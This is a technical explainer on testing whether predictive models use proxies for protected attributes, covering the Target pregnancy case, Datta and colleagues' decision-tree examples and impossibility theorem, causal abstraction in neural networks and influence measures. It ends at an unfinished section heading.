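# Testing whether a model uses proxies for sensitive attributes: the causal influence of intermediate computations

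## Why a model's outputs cannot settle whether it uses a proxy

Banks, employers, insurers and advertisers use predictive models to make decisions about people, and laws or policies often forbid basing those decisions on protected attributes, such as race, sex, religion or health. Leaving a protected attribute out of the data is rarely enough to comply, because other data carry much of the same information. For example, a home address can indicate race, and a shopping basket can indicate pregnancy. A quantity strongly associated with a protected attribute is called a proxy for it. A model that computes a proxy and uses the result can still make the decisions that the rule forbids.

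Deleting the proxies as well is hard. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, points out that it is far from obvious what counts as a proxy for race. Many ordinary facts about a person are statistically related to race or sex, and banning all of them would leave little to predict with. It is more useful to ask whether any step of a particular model's calculation picks out the protected attribute, and whether the decision depends on that step. An auditor can try to answer this from the model's inputs and outputs alone, or can examine the steps in between. The first approach needs less access, but it fails even on models with only two inputs.

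### A retailer that predicts pregnancy

The standard example comes from the American retailer Target. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012) reports that two Target marketers asked Andrew Pole, a newly hired statistician, whether he could identify pregnant customers who did not want the store to know. Pole studied women who had volunteered their due dates in the store's baby-shower registry, and looked at how their purchases changed as the date approached. These women bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and supplements such as calcium, magnesium and zinc during the first 20 weeks. Pole used purchases of about 25 products to give each shopper a pregnancy score and estimate her due date. He then scored every regular female shopper in the national database and produced a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant.

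Some women reacted badly to the mailings that followed. An executive quoted by Duhigg said Target then began to surround the baby products with things a pregnant woman would never buy, such as a lawn mower next to the diapers, so that the selection looked random. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccuracies but declined to say which, so the details depend on the accounts of Pole and of employees Duhigg does not name.

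Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) built a theory on the Target case in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*. They point out that Target inferred pregnancy on purpose, but that the concern remains even if nobody draws the inference explicitly. An implicit inference is harder to notice. A learning algorithm that uses purchase histories only to predict who will respond to an advertisement may produce a pregnancy detector as a by-product.

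### Four decision trees

In this setting, a model is a function that takes a list of a person's features, such as past purchases, and returns an output, such as which advertisement to show. The population is the people to whom the retailer applies the model, and the population distribution describes how often each combination of features and protected attribute occurs among them. Whether something is a proxy depends on this distribution as well as on the model. For example, buying scent-free lotion may be a good sign of pregnancy among a store's shoppers in general but not among those with eczema.

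Datta and colleagues illustrate the problem with four small decision trees, models that apply a series of tests and follow a branch according to each result. Each tree chooses between an advertisement for baby products and some other advertisement. Of four equally common products, prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion are associated with pregnancy, while alcohol and camping gear are associated with not being pregnant. The retailer also knows each customer's "retail engagement", which is high if the customer looks at advertisements and low otherwise, and is unrelated to pregnancy.

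Suppose 800 customers have each bought exactly one of four products, with 200 buyers per product. The 400 who bought vitamins or lotion are all pregnant and the other 400 are not, so the product a customer bought predicts pregnancy perfectly. Half the customers in each group have high engagement.

| Tree | Who gets the baby advertisement | Pregnant customers who get it | Other customers who get it |
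|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | Customers whose pharmacy record shows a pregnancy | 400 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| Inferred use | Buyers of vitamins or lotion | 400 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| No use | Buyers of vitamins or alcohol | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| Masked use | Buyers of vitamins or lotion with high engagement, and buyers of alcohol or camping gear with low engagement | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 |

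The no-use tree and the masked tree both send the baby advertisement to half of the pregnant customers and half of the others, so receiving it reveals nothing about whether a customer is pregnant. But the two trees reach these figures differently. The no-use tree groups vitamins with alcohol, which mixes pregnant customers with others. The masked tree first separates the pregnant customers from everyone else, then uses engagement to even out the totals. Customers with low engagement do not look at advertisements, so only pregnant women see the baby advertisement.

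The masking is exact only because engagement splits evenly. Datta and colleagues specify that engagement is independent of pregnancy, but independence does not guarantee an even split. If 70 percent of customers had high engagement, the masked tree would send the baby advertisement to 70 percent of the pregnant customers and 30 percent of the others, and anyone who compared the two groups would notice. Partial masking is less unusual than exact masking, and it also misleads. With a 55 to 45 split, an auditor would find a modest gap of ten percentage points, even though the model's first step sorts people by pregnancy without error.

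The no-use tree takes in purchases, which reveal pregnancy, but it discards that information. It keeps only whether the product was either vitamins or alcohol, and that answer does not reveal who is pregnant. A stricter rule that rejected any model whose inputs could reveal a protected attribute would reject most machine learning models because, as Datta and colleagues note, some combination of features will predict almost any attribute if there are enough of them.

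### Two tests from outside

Auditors have different levels of access to a model. Some have only records of past decisions. Others can also submit their own inputs and see the outputs, which is called black-box access. Auditors with white-box access can read the program itself. The two standard tests need only the first two kinds of access.

Comparing outcomes between groups requires only records of decisions and each person's protected attribute. This test flags the explicit tree and the inferred tree, and it correctly passes the no-use tree. But it also passes the masked tree, where the figures are identical.

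The other standard test is an experiment in which the auditor changes only the protected attribute in the input and checks whether the output changes. The test works for the explicit tree, where switching the pharmacy record from pregnant to not pregnant changes the advertisement. The other three trees don't take pregnancy as an input, so changing it has no effect, and the test can't show whether they infer pregnancy from something else.

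The experimenter could try to rescue both tests by varying the purchases, since those are an input. Replacing vitamins with alcohol changes the advertisement in the masked tree, and replacing vitamins with lotion changes it in the no-use tree. Both trees respond to purchases, and purchases predict pregnancy equally well in both, so the experimenter cannot tell the trees apart this way.

Comparing outcomes within subgroups is more promising. Among customers with high engagement, the masked tree sends the baby advertisement to every pregnant customer and to nobody else, so the association with pregnancy becomes visible. Datta and colleagues cite FairTest, a toolkit by Tramèr and colleagues that searches for subgroups with unwarranted associations, and regard it as complementary to their own method. But a search through subgroups can also raise a false alarm. Among customers who bought vitamins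 or camping gear, the no-use tree also sends the baby advertisement to every pregnant customer and to nobody else, but only because of how the group was selected. An auditor therefore has to know which subgroups are worth examining, and the best guide is the model's structure, which the auditor cannot see.

With unlimited queries, an auditor could record the output of models as small as these for every possible input. Datta and colleagues claim only that it is "non-trivial" to distinguish the masked tree from the no-use tree by black-box measurement of associations. A complete record is infeasible for a model with dozens of features, and even a complete record would not settle whether the model uses a proxy, because two programs can produce the same outputs by different steps.

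A real dataset shows a weak version of the same effect. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) examines the promotion exams of 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, the subject of the US Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The paper represents the promotion rule as a decision tree with one branch for lieutenant candidates and another for captain candidates. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the outcome of the whole tree had an association of 0.044 with minority status, while the two branches had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. Combining the branches slightly weakened the association, even though nobody designed the rule to hide anything. The differences and the sample are small, so the case is better evidence that this can happen by accident than that it happens often.

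### A test from inside

The alternative is to test the model's intermediate computations, the parts whose results the rest of the model takes as input. This involves checking whether a computation's result is strongly associated with the protected attribute in the population, and then whether replacing that result with another value, while holding everything else fixed, changes the model's output.

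If the answer to both questions is yes, the model uses a proxy, and the step in question is the witness, the specific evidence an auditor can point to. In practice, each answer can be a matter of degree, so an auditor sets one threshold for how strong the association must be and another for how often the output must change.

The masked tree fails this test at its first branch, where the question is whether the customer bought vitamins or lotion. The answer matches whether she is pregnant for all 800 customers, and overwriting it changes the advertisement for every customer, whatever their engagement. In the no-use tree, the question is whether the customer bought vitamins or alcohol. Overwriting that answer also changes every advertisement, but the answer is yes for half of the pregnant customers and half of the others, so it is not a proxy and the tree passes.

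Both halves of the test are necessary. Without the first, the test would wrongly flag the no-use tree, whose only step has as much effect on the output as a step can have. The second rules out cases like a program that calculates a pregnancy score, stores it and never uses it again. The score is an excellent proxy, but overwriting it wouldn't change which advertisements customers get.

According to Datta and colleagues, this kind of test requires white-box access to the model, a representative dataset, and knowledge of the protected attribute for the people in that dataset. Stores seldom record who is pregnant, so an auditor may have to infer pregnancy to check that the model does not. Datta and colleagues defend this on the ground that the auditor's purpose is different and justified. They expect an internal auditor or a trusted third party to run the test, which would also ease companies'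 worries about exposing their models.

Datta and colleagues also assume that the company cooperates and does not try to evade detection. This assumption is a little inconsistent with the masked tree, which they present as the work of a retailer with something to hide. In the paper with the firefighter data, they acknowledge that someone can deliberately defeat the method by writing the program in a way that breaks up the telltale step. The masked tree shows that outputs can mislead, but it is a poor guide to how well the test would work against a company determined to evade it.

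### The origin in use privacy

The test grew out of research on privacy, much of which tries to stop information from reaching people who should not have it. Datta and colleagues consider this hopeless in cases like Target's, because a company that holds detailed profiles and knows enough about the world can always infer some sensitive facts. They propose instead to restrict how the company uses the information, an aim they call use privacy. A system satisfies use privacy if it can "simulate ignorance" of the protected attribute, meaning that its decisions use neither the attribute nor its proxies. This can happen either because the model does not infer the attribute, even though it could, or because it infers the attribute but the inference does not affect its decisions. The two halves of the test check for these two possibilities.

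Use privacy differs from differential privacy, a better-known standard that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of a computation. A model can satisfy either standard and violate the other. A poster abstract by Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, also titled *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, explains the difference by picturing a database as a table in which each row holds one person's data. Differential privacy limits the effect of any single row on the output, while use privacy limits the effect of a column, such as pregnancy status, and of the proxies for that column.

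The paper with the firefighter data, a companion published the same year, applies the same definition to discrimination. Its four trees are for a bank deciding on home loans, with race in place of pregnancy and zip codes in place of purchases. In the masked version, the bank accepts interested applicants from mostly white zip codes and rejects interested applicants from mostly black ones. It balances its figures by offering loans to people in the mostly black zip codes who have shown little interest and would probably decline. Both papers leave it to a person to judge whether a particular proxy use is wrong, since a lender may have good reason to consider income even where income is correlated with a protected attribute.

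## What counts as an intermediate computation

To test a model by examining its internals, an auditor first needs to decide which parts count as intermediate computations, and the result can depend on that choice. Each question in a small decision tree seems to count as one, though a tree with different questions can make the same decisions. A neural network contains no such questions, only long chains of arithmetic.

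### Splitting a program in two

Datta and colleagues define an intermediate computation by decomposing a program p into two smaller programs, p1 and p2, and a new variable u. The program p1 is the intermediate computation being tested, and p2 is the rest of the model, which takes the result of p1 as an input named u. The decomposition is valid if substituting p1 for u in p2 gives back p.

Take the program "if x + y is at most 0 then 1 else 0". One decomposition has "x + y" as p1 and "if u is at most 0 then 1 else 0" as p2. Datta and colleagues count eight places where an auditor can cut this program:

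- the whole program
- the condition "x + y is at most 0"
- the sum x + y
- the inputs x and y
- the three constants, which are the 0 in the condition and the outputs 1 and 0

Each constant has the same value for everyone, so it cannot be a proxy. The other five are candidates. They include the inputs, so the definition covers models that use the protected attribute directly. The whole program is also a candidate, which means the output can be a proxy. In the masked tree from the retail example, p1 is the question of whether the customer bought vitamins or lotion, and p2 is the whole tree with u in place of that question.

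The difference x − y is not on the list, because the program never calculates it. The sum would not be on the list either if a programmer wrote the condition in the equivalent form "x is at most −y". The list also depends on the language used to describe the model. Datta and colleagues use a simple language with arithmetic, comparisons, logical connectives and if-then-else, which is enough for decision trees, linear and logistic regression, and several other common models. In their companion paper on discrimination, they note that the choice of language reflects how much of the model the analyst can see.

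### An impossibility theorem

It would be more convenient to have a definition that ignored how a program is written. Such a definition, called semantic, looks only at the input-output function, so two programs that always return the same output get the same verdict and nobody can change the verdict by rewriting the code. A definition that depends on the code is called syntactic. Datta and colleagues set out four requirements that a semantic definition of proxy use should meet:

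- Explicit use: if the protected attribute is an input, and changing it can change the output, the model has proxy use.
- Preprocessing: if a model has proxy use, it still has it after someone replaces one input with a calculation from the other inputs that always gives the same value in the population.
- Dummy: adding or removing an input that the model ignores does not affect the verdict.
- Independence: if the inputs taken together are statistically independent of the protected attribute, the model does not have proxy use.

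The preprocessing requirement makes this a definition of *proxy* use, because under it a retailer that infers pregnancy from purchases counts as using pregnancy status, just as one that reads it from a pharmacy record does. The independence requirement reflects the idea that a model cannot use information it has no way to infer.

Datta and colleagues prove that no semantic definition meets all four. The proof needs only three bits. Let X and Z be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let Z be the protected attribute. Let Y be X xor Z, where "xor" (exclusive or) gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The population then contains four equally common kinds of people:

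| X | Z | Y = X xor Z | Y xor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Knowing any one of X, Y and Z reveals nothing about either of the others, but knowing two of them determines the third. The last column equals X because xoring with Z twice cancels out.

Now suppose that some semantic definition meets all four requirements.

1. Start with a model that takes Y and Z and returns Y xor Z. Changing Z always changes the output, so by explicit use the model has proxy use of Z.
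2. Add X as an input that the model ignores. By the dummy requirement, the model still has proxy use.
3. Replace Y with X xor Z, which always has the same value. By preprocessing, the model still has proxy use. It now calculates (X xor Z) xor Z, and this function always returns X.
4. The output no longer depends on Z, so remove Z from the inputs. By the dummy requirement, a model that takes X alone and returns X has proxy use of Z.
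5. But X is independent of Z, so by the independence requirement this model does not have proxy use. This is a contradiction.

### Which requirement to give up

A model should not be excused just because its output is independent of the protected attribute, since that standard would also excuse the masked tree. If Z is pregnancy and Y is high engagement, the masked tree's rule is Y xor Z, with 0 for the baby advertisement and 1 for the other one. This answers a possible objection to the first step, that the model may do no harm because the output of Y xor Z equals X, which has nothing to do with Z. For example, Y might be a test score that is distorted by sex, and the model might use sex to remove the distortion.

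The preprocessing requirement looks more open to challenge, but the proof survives even if the critic narrows the requirement to cases where someone replaces the protected attribute itself. The critic might narrow it because step 3 replaces Y, which is not a proxy for Z, with a calculation that uses Z, and this seems far from a retailer inferring pregnancy. But X xor Y always equals Z, so step 3 can replace Z instead of Y. The model becomes Y xor (X xor Y), which again reduces to X, and the last two steps work with Y as the ignored input. To block the proof, the critic would have to let a company escape the definition by inferring the protected attribute, which is the practice the definition is meant to catch.

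The proof uses the dummy requirement in both directions. If adding an ignored input could remove proxy use, a company could clear its model by attaching an irrelevant column of data. If removing an ignored input could remove proxy use, a model could be at fault merely because an unused pregnancy column was in the same database. A more reasonable way to reject the requirement is to count a change to Z only when the resulting combination of inputs occurs in the population. Every combination of Y and Z occurs, so the model in step 1 still has proxy use. Once X is also an input, changing Z alone always produces a combination that no real person has, so the proxy use disappears. This position is consistent, but it makes the verdict depend on which unused columns the auditor includes.

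Independence is the hardest to give up, because a critic who did so would have to condemn a model whose only input predicts the protected attribute no better than a coin flip.

The critic could also reply that exact cancellation is rare in real data, which is probably true. The theorem does not show that the four requirements often conflict in practice. It rules out a semantic definition that works for every model and population, but a rule of thumb that usually works could still exist.

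### Judging the program instead of the function

The proof also relies on treating (X xor Z) xor Z and X as the same model because they compute the same function. Datta and colleagues drop this assumption. Under their definition, the program "(X xor Z) xor Z" has proxy use. If p1 is the last Z, then p2 is "(X xor Z) xor u", whose output changes whenever u does. The program "X" has no proxy use because its only step is unrelated to Z.

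The four requirements no longer conflict when they are restated for programs, and two of them, explicit use and preprocessing, are enough to build the definition. If u is a proxy that can change the output of p2, then p2 has proxy use by the explicit use requirement. Substituting p1 for u preserves proxy use by the preprocessing requirement, so the original program has it too.

The drawback is that two programs that treat every person identically can get different verdicts. The program "(X xor Z) xor Z" fails even though nobody's result depends on Z, and software that automatically simplifies code could make it pass without changing any decisions. Conversely, rewriting a program can hide a real proxy, for example if the masked tree checked for each product separately, so that no single check picked out all the pregnant customers.

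Datta and colleagues reduce this dependence on wording in two ways. First, they ignore the order in which terms are added. If a programmer writes a three-term model as (a + b) + c, then a + b is a step but a + c is not, so an auditor who checked only the written steps would miss a proxy made up of a and c. Their implementation allows any group of terms to be p1, so it can find some distributed proxies, which are spread over several parts of a program. This makes the search longer. Three terms form 7 possible groups, but 30 terms form more than a billion, and Datta and colleagues acknowledge that checking every subprogram can become infeasible. The second way applies to linear regression, where an auditor can also consider components that contain only a fraction of each term.

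The other remedy is to treat repeated copies of a term as one proxy. Suppose three decision trees vote on an outcome and all begin with the same question. Overwriting the answer in all three trees changes the result, even if overwriting it in only one leaves the majority unchanged. Datta and colleagues therefore let u replace several copies of a term at once. They also keep the individual copies on the list, which matters for the xor program. Replacing both copies of Z gives "(X xor u) xor u", which never depends on u, so the definition catches this program only by testing one copy at a time.

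These remedies still miss cases where many different terms have a weak influence individually but a strong one together. They also do not extend easily to deep neural networks, which the language can express only as programs far too large to search. Datta and colleagues expect deep learning to need new kinds of abstraction.

### Steps inside a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit computes its activation from the activations in the previous layer. An auditor can cut the network after any layer and treat the remaining layers as p2. It is less clear which quantities in that layer should count as the results of intermediate computations.

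The simplest choice is to count each unit, or each set of units, as a step. This works if the network stores each concept in its own units, but networks often spread a concept across many units that also store other things. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network trained to compare two pairs of objects and decide whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious method has two intermediate steps, each checking whether one pair matches. In earlier work, Geiger and others could not find these steps in any set of units, but they did find them after rotating the layer's coordinates so that each new coordinate was a weighted combination of the units.

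Such a combination corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Suppose a layer has two units with activations 3 and 1, so their sum is 4 and their difference is 2. To overwrite the sum with 0 while keeping the difference at 2, the auditor sets the units to 1 and −1. If the auditor instead kept the second unit at 1, the first would have to be −1. An intervention on a direction is therefore well defined only if the auditor also specifies what stays fixed. Several directions together form a subspace, which can represent a concept that takes more than one number to describe.

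Converting activations to sums and differences and then back leaves the network's function unchanged, but it makes those sums and differences available as intermediate steps. Reordering a sum in a linear model has the same effect. Researchers disagree about how much recoding to allow, particularly whether to allow non-linear maps, which can transform the activations in any reversible way.

### Unrestricted maps

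*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens without any limit, using causal abstraction, a framework for deciding whether a network implements a particular algorithm. A researcher chooses an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of these to the algorithm's steps. The network implements the algorithm if overwriting the coordinates assigned to a step always has the same effect on the output as overwriting that step in the algorithm.

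Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, under four further conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

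Under these conditions, the map can extract any fact about the input from the activations, because they preserve everything about it. Some activations also produce each possible output, so the map can translate an edited step into activations that give the desired answer.

The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do their task. In one task, a language model reads about one person giving something to another and has to predict the recipient's name. Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models available at many stages of training. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly even before training, when their weights were still random. A network with random weights could hardly contain the algorithm, so the match must have come from the map.

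This result and the 2017 theorem both concern the limits of a definition, but they assume different levels of access to the model. The 2017 theorem, by Datta and colleagues, shows that four reasonable requirements conflict when an auditor sees only inputs and outputs. Sutter and colleagues assume a researcher who sees everything inside the network, and they prove that even this access does not settle what counts as an intermediate computation if the researcher can recode the activations in any way. The 2017 theorem covers all semantic definitions, while the 2025 theorem depends on conditions about the network and does not apply if only linear maps are allowed.

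Suppose a network takes X and Z and returns X, while carrying Z along unused. One algorithm for this simply returns X. Another copies Z, computes X xor Z, and then xors the result with the copy. If the network meets the conditions of the 2025 theorem, there is an alignment map for each algorithm. Under the map for the second algorithm, the copy of Z is a perfect proxy, and flipping it flips the output. An auditor could therefore produce a witness against a network that doesn't use Z. Datta and colleagues avoided their own theorem by looking at how a model is written, but unrestricted maps erase the differences between ways of writing it, so the auditor again has only the function to work with.

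### Replies, and a problem with linear maps

Geiger and colleagues compare the 2025 theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if the map between them is loose enough. Geiger and colleagues accept that a contrived map still gives real control over the network, and that this counts as implementation in a minimal sense. But they argue that such a map need not be a good explanation, because a good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs.

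They illustrate the problem with a circuit that takes four bits. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and then whether these answers agree. A rewired version stores only the first answer and the final result. The missing answer can still be recovered by comparing the two stored bits, which is the same cancellation as in the xor proof. However, to reproduce the effect of overwriting the first answer in the original circuit, an experimenter has to change one stored bit and replace the rule that produces the other. Many people would hesitate to say that the rewired circuit contains the missing step.

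One experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports the emphasis on new inputs. The maps worked on unseen sentences when the people's names had appeared in the sentences used to fit the maps, but failed when the names were new. Testing a suspected proxy on more people of the same kind may therefore not be strict enough. The auditor could also repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the same proxy turns up there, the search probably created it.

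The other common reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This is partly justified, since later layers can easily read information that is stored linearly. But an auditor who uses only linear maps could miss a proxy that the network stores in another form. Geiger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of a non-linear step in a large pretrained language model, though they cite one in small networks trained to repeat sequences.

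Linear maps can also create false witnesses, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates. In its hypothetical example, a unit added to a language model records the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, but has no connection to anything later in the network. Another unit controls the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are", and its value is −1 because the subject is singular. The sum of the two units is therefore −2 for a man and 0 for a woman, and their difference is 0 for the man. Replacing the man's sum with the woman's while keeping his difference at 0 sets both units to 0. This moves the verb unit halfway to "are", even though the man and the woman differed only in a unit that affects nothing. A linear map that also stretches the coordinates can move the verb unit the rest of the way.

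Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that invertible linear maps can produce one whenever the activations separate the inputs cleanly enough, and that rotations can too under stricter conditions. They also found a map for a real model, Pythia-1b, under which the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. They consider this example benign because no researcher would propose that English works this way. The problem is worse for an auditor, who is looking for links between gender and unrelated outputs.

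Sutter and colleagues checked for parasites in two ways. First, they compared the direction that separated the inputs with the direction that changed the output. The two were perpendicular in the parasites they examined, but not in ordinary subject-verb agreement. Second, they deleted a suspected parasite from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, while it was adding two-digit numbers. Its accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, which suggests that the model hardly needed the feature. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so a small drop is strong evidence that a feature is unused, but not proof.

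## Influence: whether and how often changing a step changes the output

After splitting a model into an intermediate computation p1 and a remainder p2, an auditor checks whether changing the result of p1 changes the output of p2. The auditor can ask whether this ever happens or how often it happens. One example is enough to show that it can happen, but showing that it never does requires covering every possible input.

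### Interference

Datta and colleagues call a variable influential if two of its values give different outputs while all the other inputs stay the same. In the masked tree, u represents whether the customer bought vitamins or lotion. Changing u changes the advertisement, so u is influential.

Computer security researchers call this kind of influence interference. They want to know whether a program can leak a secret, such as a password, through outputs that outsiders can see. If changing the secret never changes those outputs, the program satisfies non-interference, and outsiders cannot learn the secret from them. In an audit for proxies, u takes the place of the secret. If p2 satisfies non-interference with respect to u, the model would make the same decisions whatever value p1 produced.

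A step interferes with the output if switching it from one value to another would change the output in any circumstances, however rare. Suppose a lender's model estimates each applicant's sex but uses the estimate only for applicants over the age of 100. This counts as interference, even though the lender may never receive such an application. An estimate of sex that decided every application would also count as interference, so an auditor also needs to measure how much influence a step has.

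### Counting changed outputs

In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) developed the graded measure for a model's inputs. In their example, a moving company's hiring model takes sex and the ability to lift heavy weights as inputs, and the two are correlated. The model approves 20 percent of women. Replacing each woman's recorded sex with a random value does not change this figure, but replacing her lifting ability with a random value increases women's hiring by 20 percent. The model therefore relies on lifting ability and not on sex, although both are associated with its decisions.

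The same contrast appears in real data. Datta, Sen and Zick trained classifiers on a survey of young Americans to predict whether a person had ever been arrested, once with sex as an input and once without. For logistic regression, the association between sex and the prediction barely changed, from 0.049 with sex as an input to 0.050 without it, but the influence of sex fell from 0.135 to exactly 0. Only the influence distinguished the classifier that took sex as an input from the one that did not. The second classifier could still use other inputs as proxies for sex, so the 2017 papers also apply the measure to intermediate computations.

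The procedure for a step p1 is as follows:

1. Pick a person X at random from the population and record the model's output.
2. Pick a second person X′, the donor, independently from the same population, and run p1 on the donor's features.
3. Run p2 on X's own features, but with the donor's result as the value of u.
4. Check whether the output differs from the one recorded in the first step.

The influence of p1 is the probability that the outputs differ:

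influence = Pr[ p2(X, p1(X)) ≠ p2(X, p1(X′)) ]

Influence ranges from 0 to 1, and the auditor compares it with the threshold δ. The measure suits models that choose between a few outcomes. If the output is a number, such as a predicted salary, almost any replacement changes it slightly, so methods for linear regression use variance instead.

### The masked tree, and why rare traits score low

In the masked tree, half the customers are pregnant, half have high engagement, and the two traits are independent. The table shows what each kind of customer sees, first with her own result for u and then with a donor's.

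| Customer | Engagement | Actual advertisement | With a pregnant donor | With a donor who is not pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant | High | Baby | Baby | Other |
| Pregnant | Low | Other | Other | Baby |
| Not pregnant | High | Other | Baby | Other |
| Not pregnant | Low | Baby | Other | Baby |

In every row, either pregnant donors or non-pregnant donors change the advertisement, but not both. Half of the donors are pregnant, so the advertisement changes in half of all pairs and the influence is 0.5. The step that detects pregnancy therefore has a large influence on the output, even though the output has no association with pregnancy.

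The influence of u is less than 1, even though flipping u changes the advertisement for every customer, because a random donor often has the same result as the person being tested, and then nothing changes. If a yes-or-no step gives "yes" for a share q of the population, the donor's result differs with probability 2q(1 − q). This is at most 0.5, so no yes-or-no step can have a higher influence than the one in the masked tree.

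The maximum influence is much lower for rare traits. Suppose that only 5 percent of a store's shoppers are pregnant, and that a perfect pregnancy detector decides every advertisement. The detector's influence is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so an auditor with a threshold of 0.1 would pass the model even though it chooses advertisements only by pregnancy. This influence is an average over all shoppers. A random replacement changes the advertisement for 95 percent of the pregnant shoppers but only 5 percent of the others.

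An auditor can correct for this by dividing the influence by its ceiling, which gives 1 in this example, or by reporting a separate figure for each group. The framework of Datta, Sen and Zick allows the second option because the auditor chooses which quantity to measure changes in, such as one person's outcome, the approval rate of one group, or the gap between two groups.

### Branches that few people reach

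Many steps in a program run only for some inputs. An input reaches a step if the program has to run that step to produce the output. If a person's features never lead to a particular branch of a decision tree, overwriting a result inside that branch cannot change that person's outcome. The influence of a step is therefore a product:

influence = (share of people who reach the step) × (probability of a change among those people)

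A step's influence therefore cannot exceed the share of people who reach it. Suppose a lender's decision tree checks zip code only for the 4 percent of applicants in a narrow income band. That check's influence is at most 0.04. If replacing its result changes the decision half the time for those applicants, its influence is 0.02.

In their companion paper on discrimination, Datta and colleagues use reachability mainly to save time, by sampling only people who reach the step. The two factors are also worth reporting separately, because an influence of 0.02 could mean that a step makes a small difference to everyone or that it decides the outcome for a few applicants. The second case may be more serious, and a single threshold cannot distinguish it from the first.

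### How many pairs to sample

Computing the influence exactly can mean checking every pair of people in the dataset. Datta and colleagues used a census dataset of about 48,000 people, which contains some 2.3 billion pairs. If the step can take only a few values, the auditor can instead run p2 once per person for each value and weight the results by how common each value is. For a yes-or-no step, that takes about 96,000 runs.

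If the step has many possible values, the auditor can estimate the influence from a random sample of pairs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. To keep the error to at most α with probability at least 1 − β, it is enough to draw n pairs, where

n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2α²)

To keep the error within 0.01 with 95 percent probability (α = 0.01, β = 0.05), the auditor needs 18,445 pairs. The formula is printed correctly in both 2017 papers, but their explanations of it swap α and β.

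The required number of pairs does not depend on the size of the dataset or the model. Halving the error to 0.005 quadruples the number to 73,778, but raising the confidence increases it less. An auditor who tests 1,000 steps and wants a 95 percent chance that all the estimates are within 0.01 needs 52,984 pairs, less than three times as many as for one step. If a step is rarely reached, sampling only the people who reach it can require far fewer pairs. For example, if 5 percent of people reach the step, an error of 0.2 among them is an error of only 0.01 overall, so 47 pairs are enough.

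The time needed to estimate influence depends on how fast the model runs. Datta, Sen and Zick used a more cautious version of the bound and drew 37,000 samples. Calculating average influence took them less than a second for logistic regression but more than five minutes for a kernel support vector machine, a classifier that is slow to evaluate.

The formula covers only the error from sampling pairs. If the dataset does not represent the people the company applies the model to, the estimate can be wrong no matter how many pairs the auditor draws.

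### Redundant copies

A step can have no influence by this measure even when the model relies on it heavily, because other steps may carry the same information. Suppose a model stores the same bit in three places and outputs the majority vote, and the bit is 1 for half of the population. If the auditor replaces one copy, the other two outvote it, so each copy has an influence of 0. If the auditor replaces all three with the same donor's bit, the output becomes that bit, which differs from the original half of the time, so the three copies together have an influence of 0.5.

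Something similar happens in models that nobody designed to be redundant. Datta, Sen and Zick examined a classifier that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they checked, no single input had any influence on the prediction. They explain this with the example of a rule that gives a positive result only to people who are old and have a high income. For a young person with a low income, changing age or income alone wouldn't change the result, but changing both would.

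Their first remedy is to measure joint influence by replacing several inputs at once, taking all the replacements from the same donor so that they remain consistent with one another. As with groups of terms in a sum, the number of possible sets soon becomes too large to check. Testing only the largest sets could miss some influences, because replacing more inputs can also hide an influence, as replacing both copies of Z does in "(X xor Z) xor Z".

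The second remedy is to divide the joint influence among the inputs. Datta, Sen and Zick use the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's earnings among its members. The auditor replaces the inputs one at a time in a random order and records how much each replacement adds to the influence. An input's Shapley value is the average amount its replacement adds over all possible orders. In the majority vote, the second replacement adds 0.5 and the other two add nothing. Each copy comes second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/6, and the three values add up to the joint influence of 0.5.

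The Shapley value is a principled choice because it is the only method that gives equal credit to inputs with equal effects, distributes exactly the total, and never gives an input less credit when it contributes more to every set. It can also explain individual decisions. The classifier put one man in the census data in the low-income group, although he had capital gains of over $14,000 and only 2.1 percent of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. According to the Shapley values, this was mainly because of his marital status, relationship status and education.

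Shapley values can fail to detect a proxy, though, when the model contains many copies of it. With 101 copies of the bit instead of three, each copy would get a Shapley value of about 0.005, and an auditor with a threshold of 0.01 would flag none of them, although together they determine the output. Their joint influence would be 0.5 regardless of the number of copies. Joint influence is therefore better for detecting proxy use, while Shapley values are more useful for dividing responsibility afterwards. The 2017 papers use joint influence, but only for identical copies of a term.

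### Proving that a step has no influence

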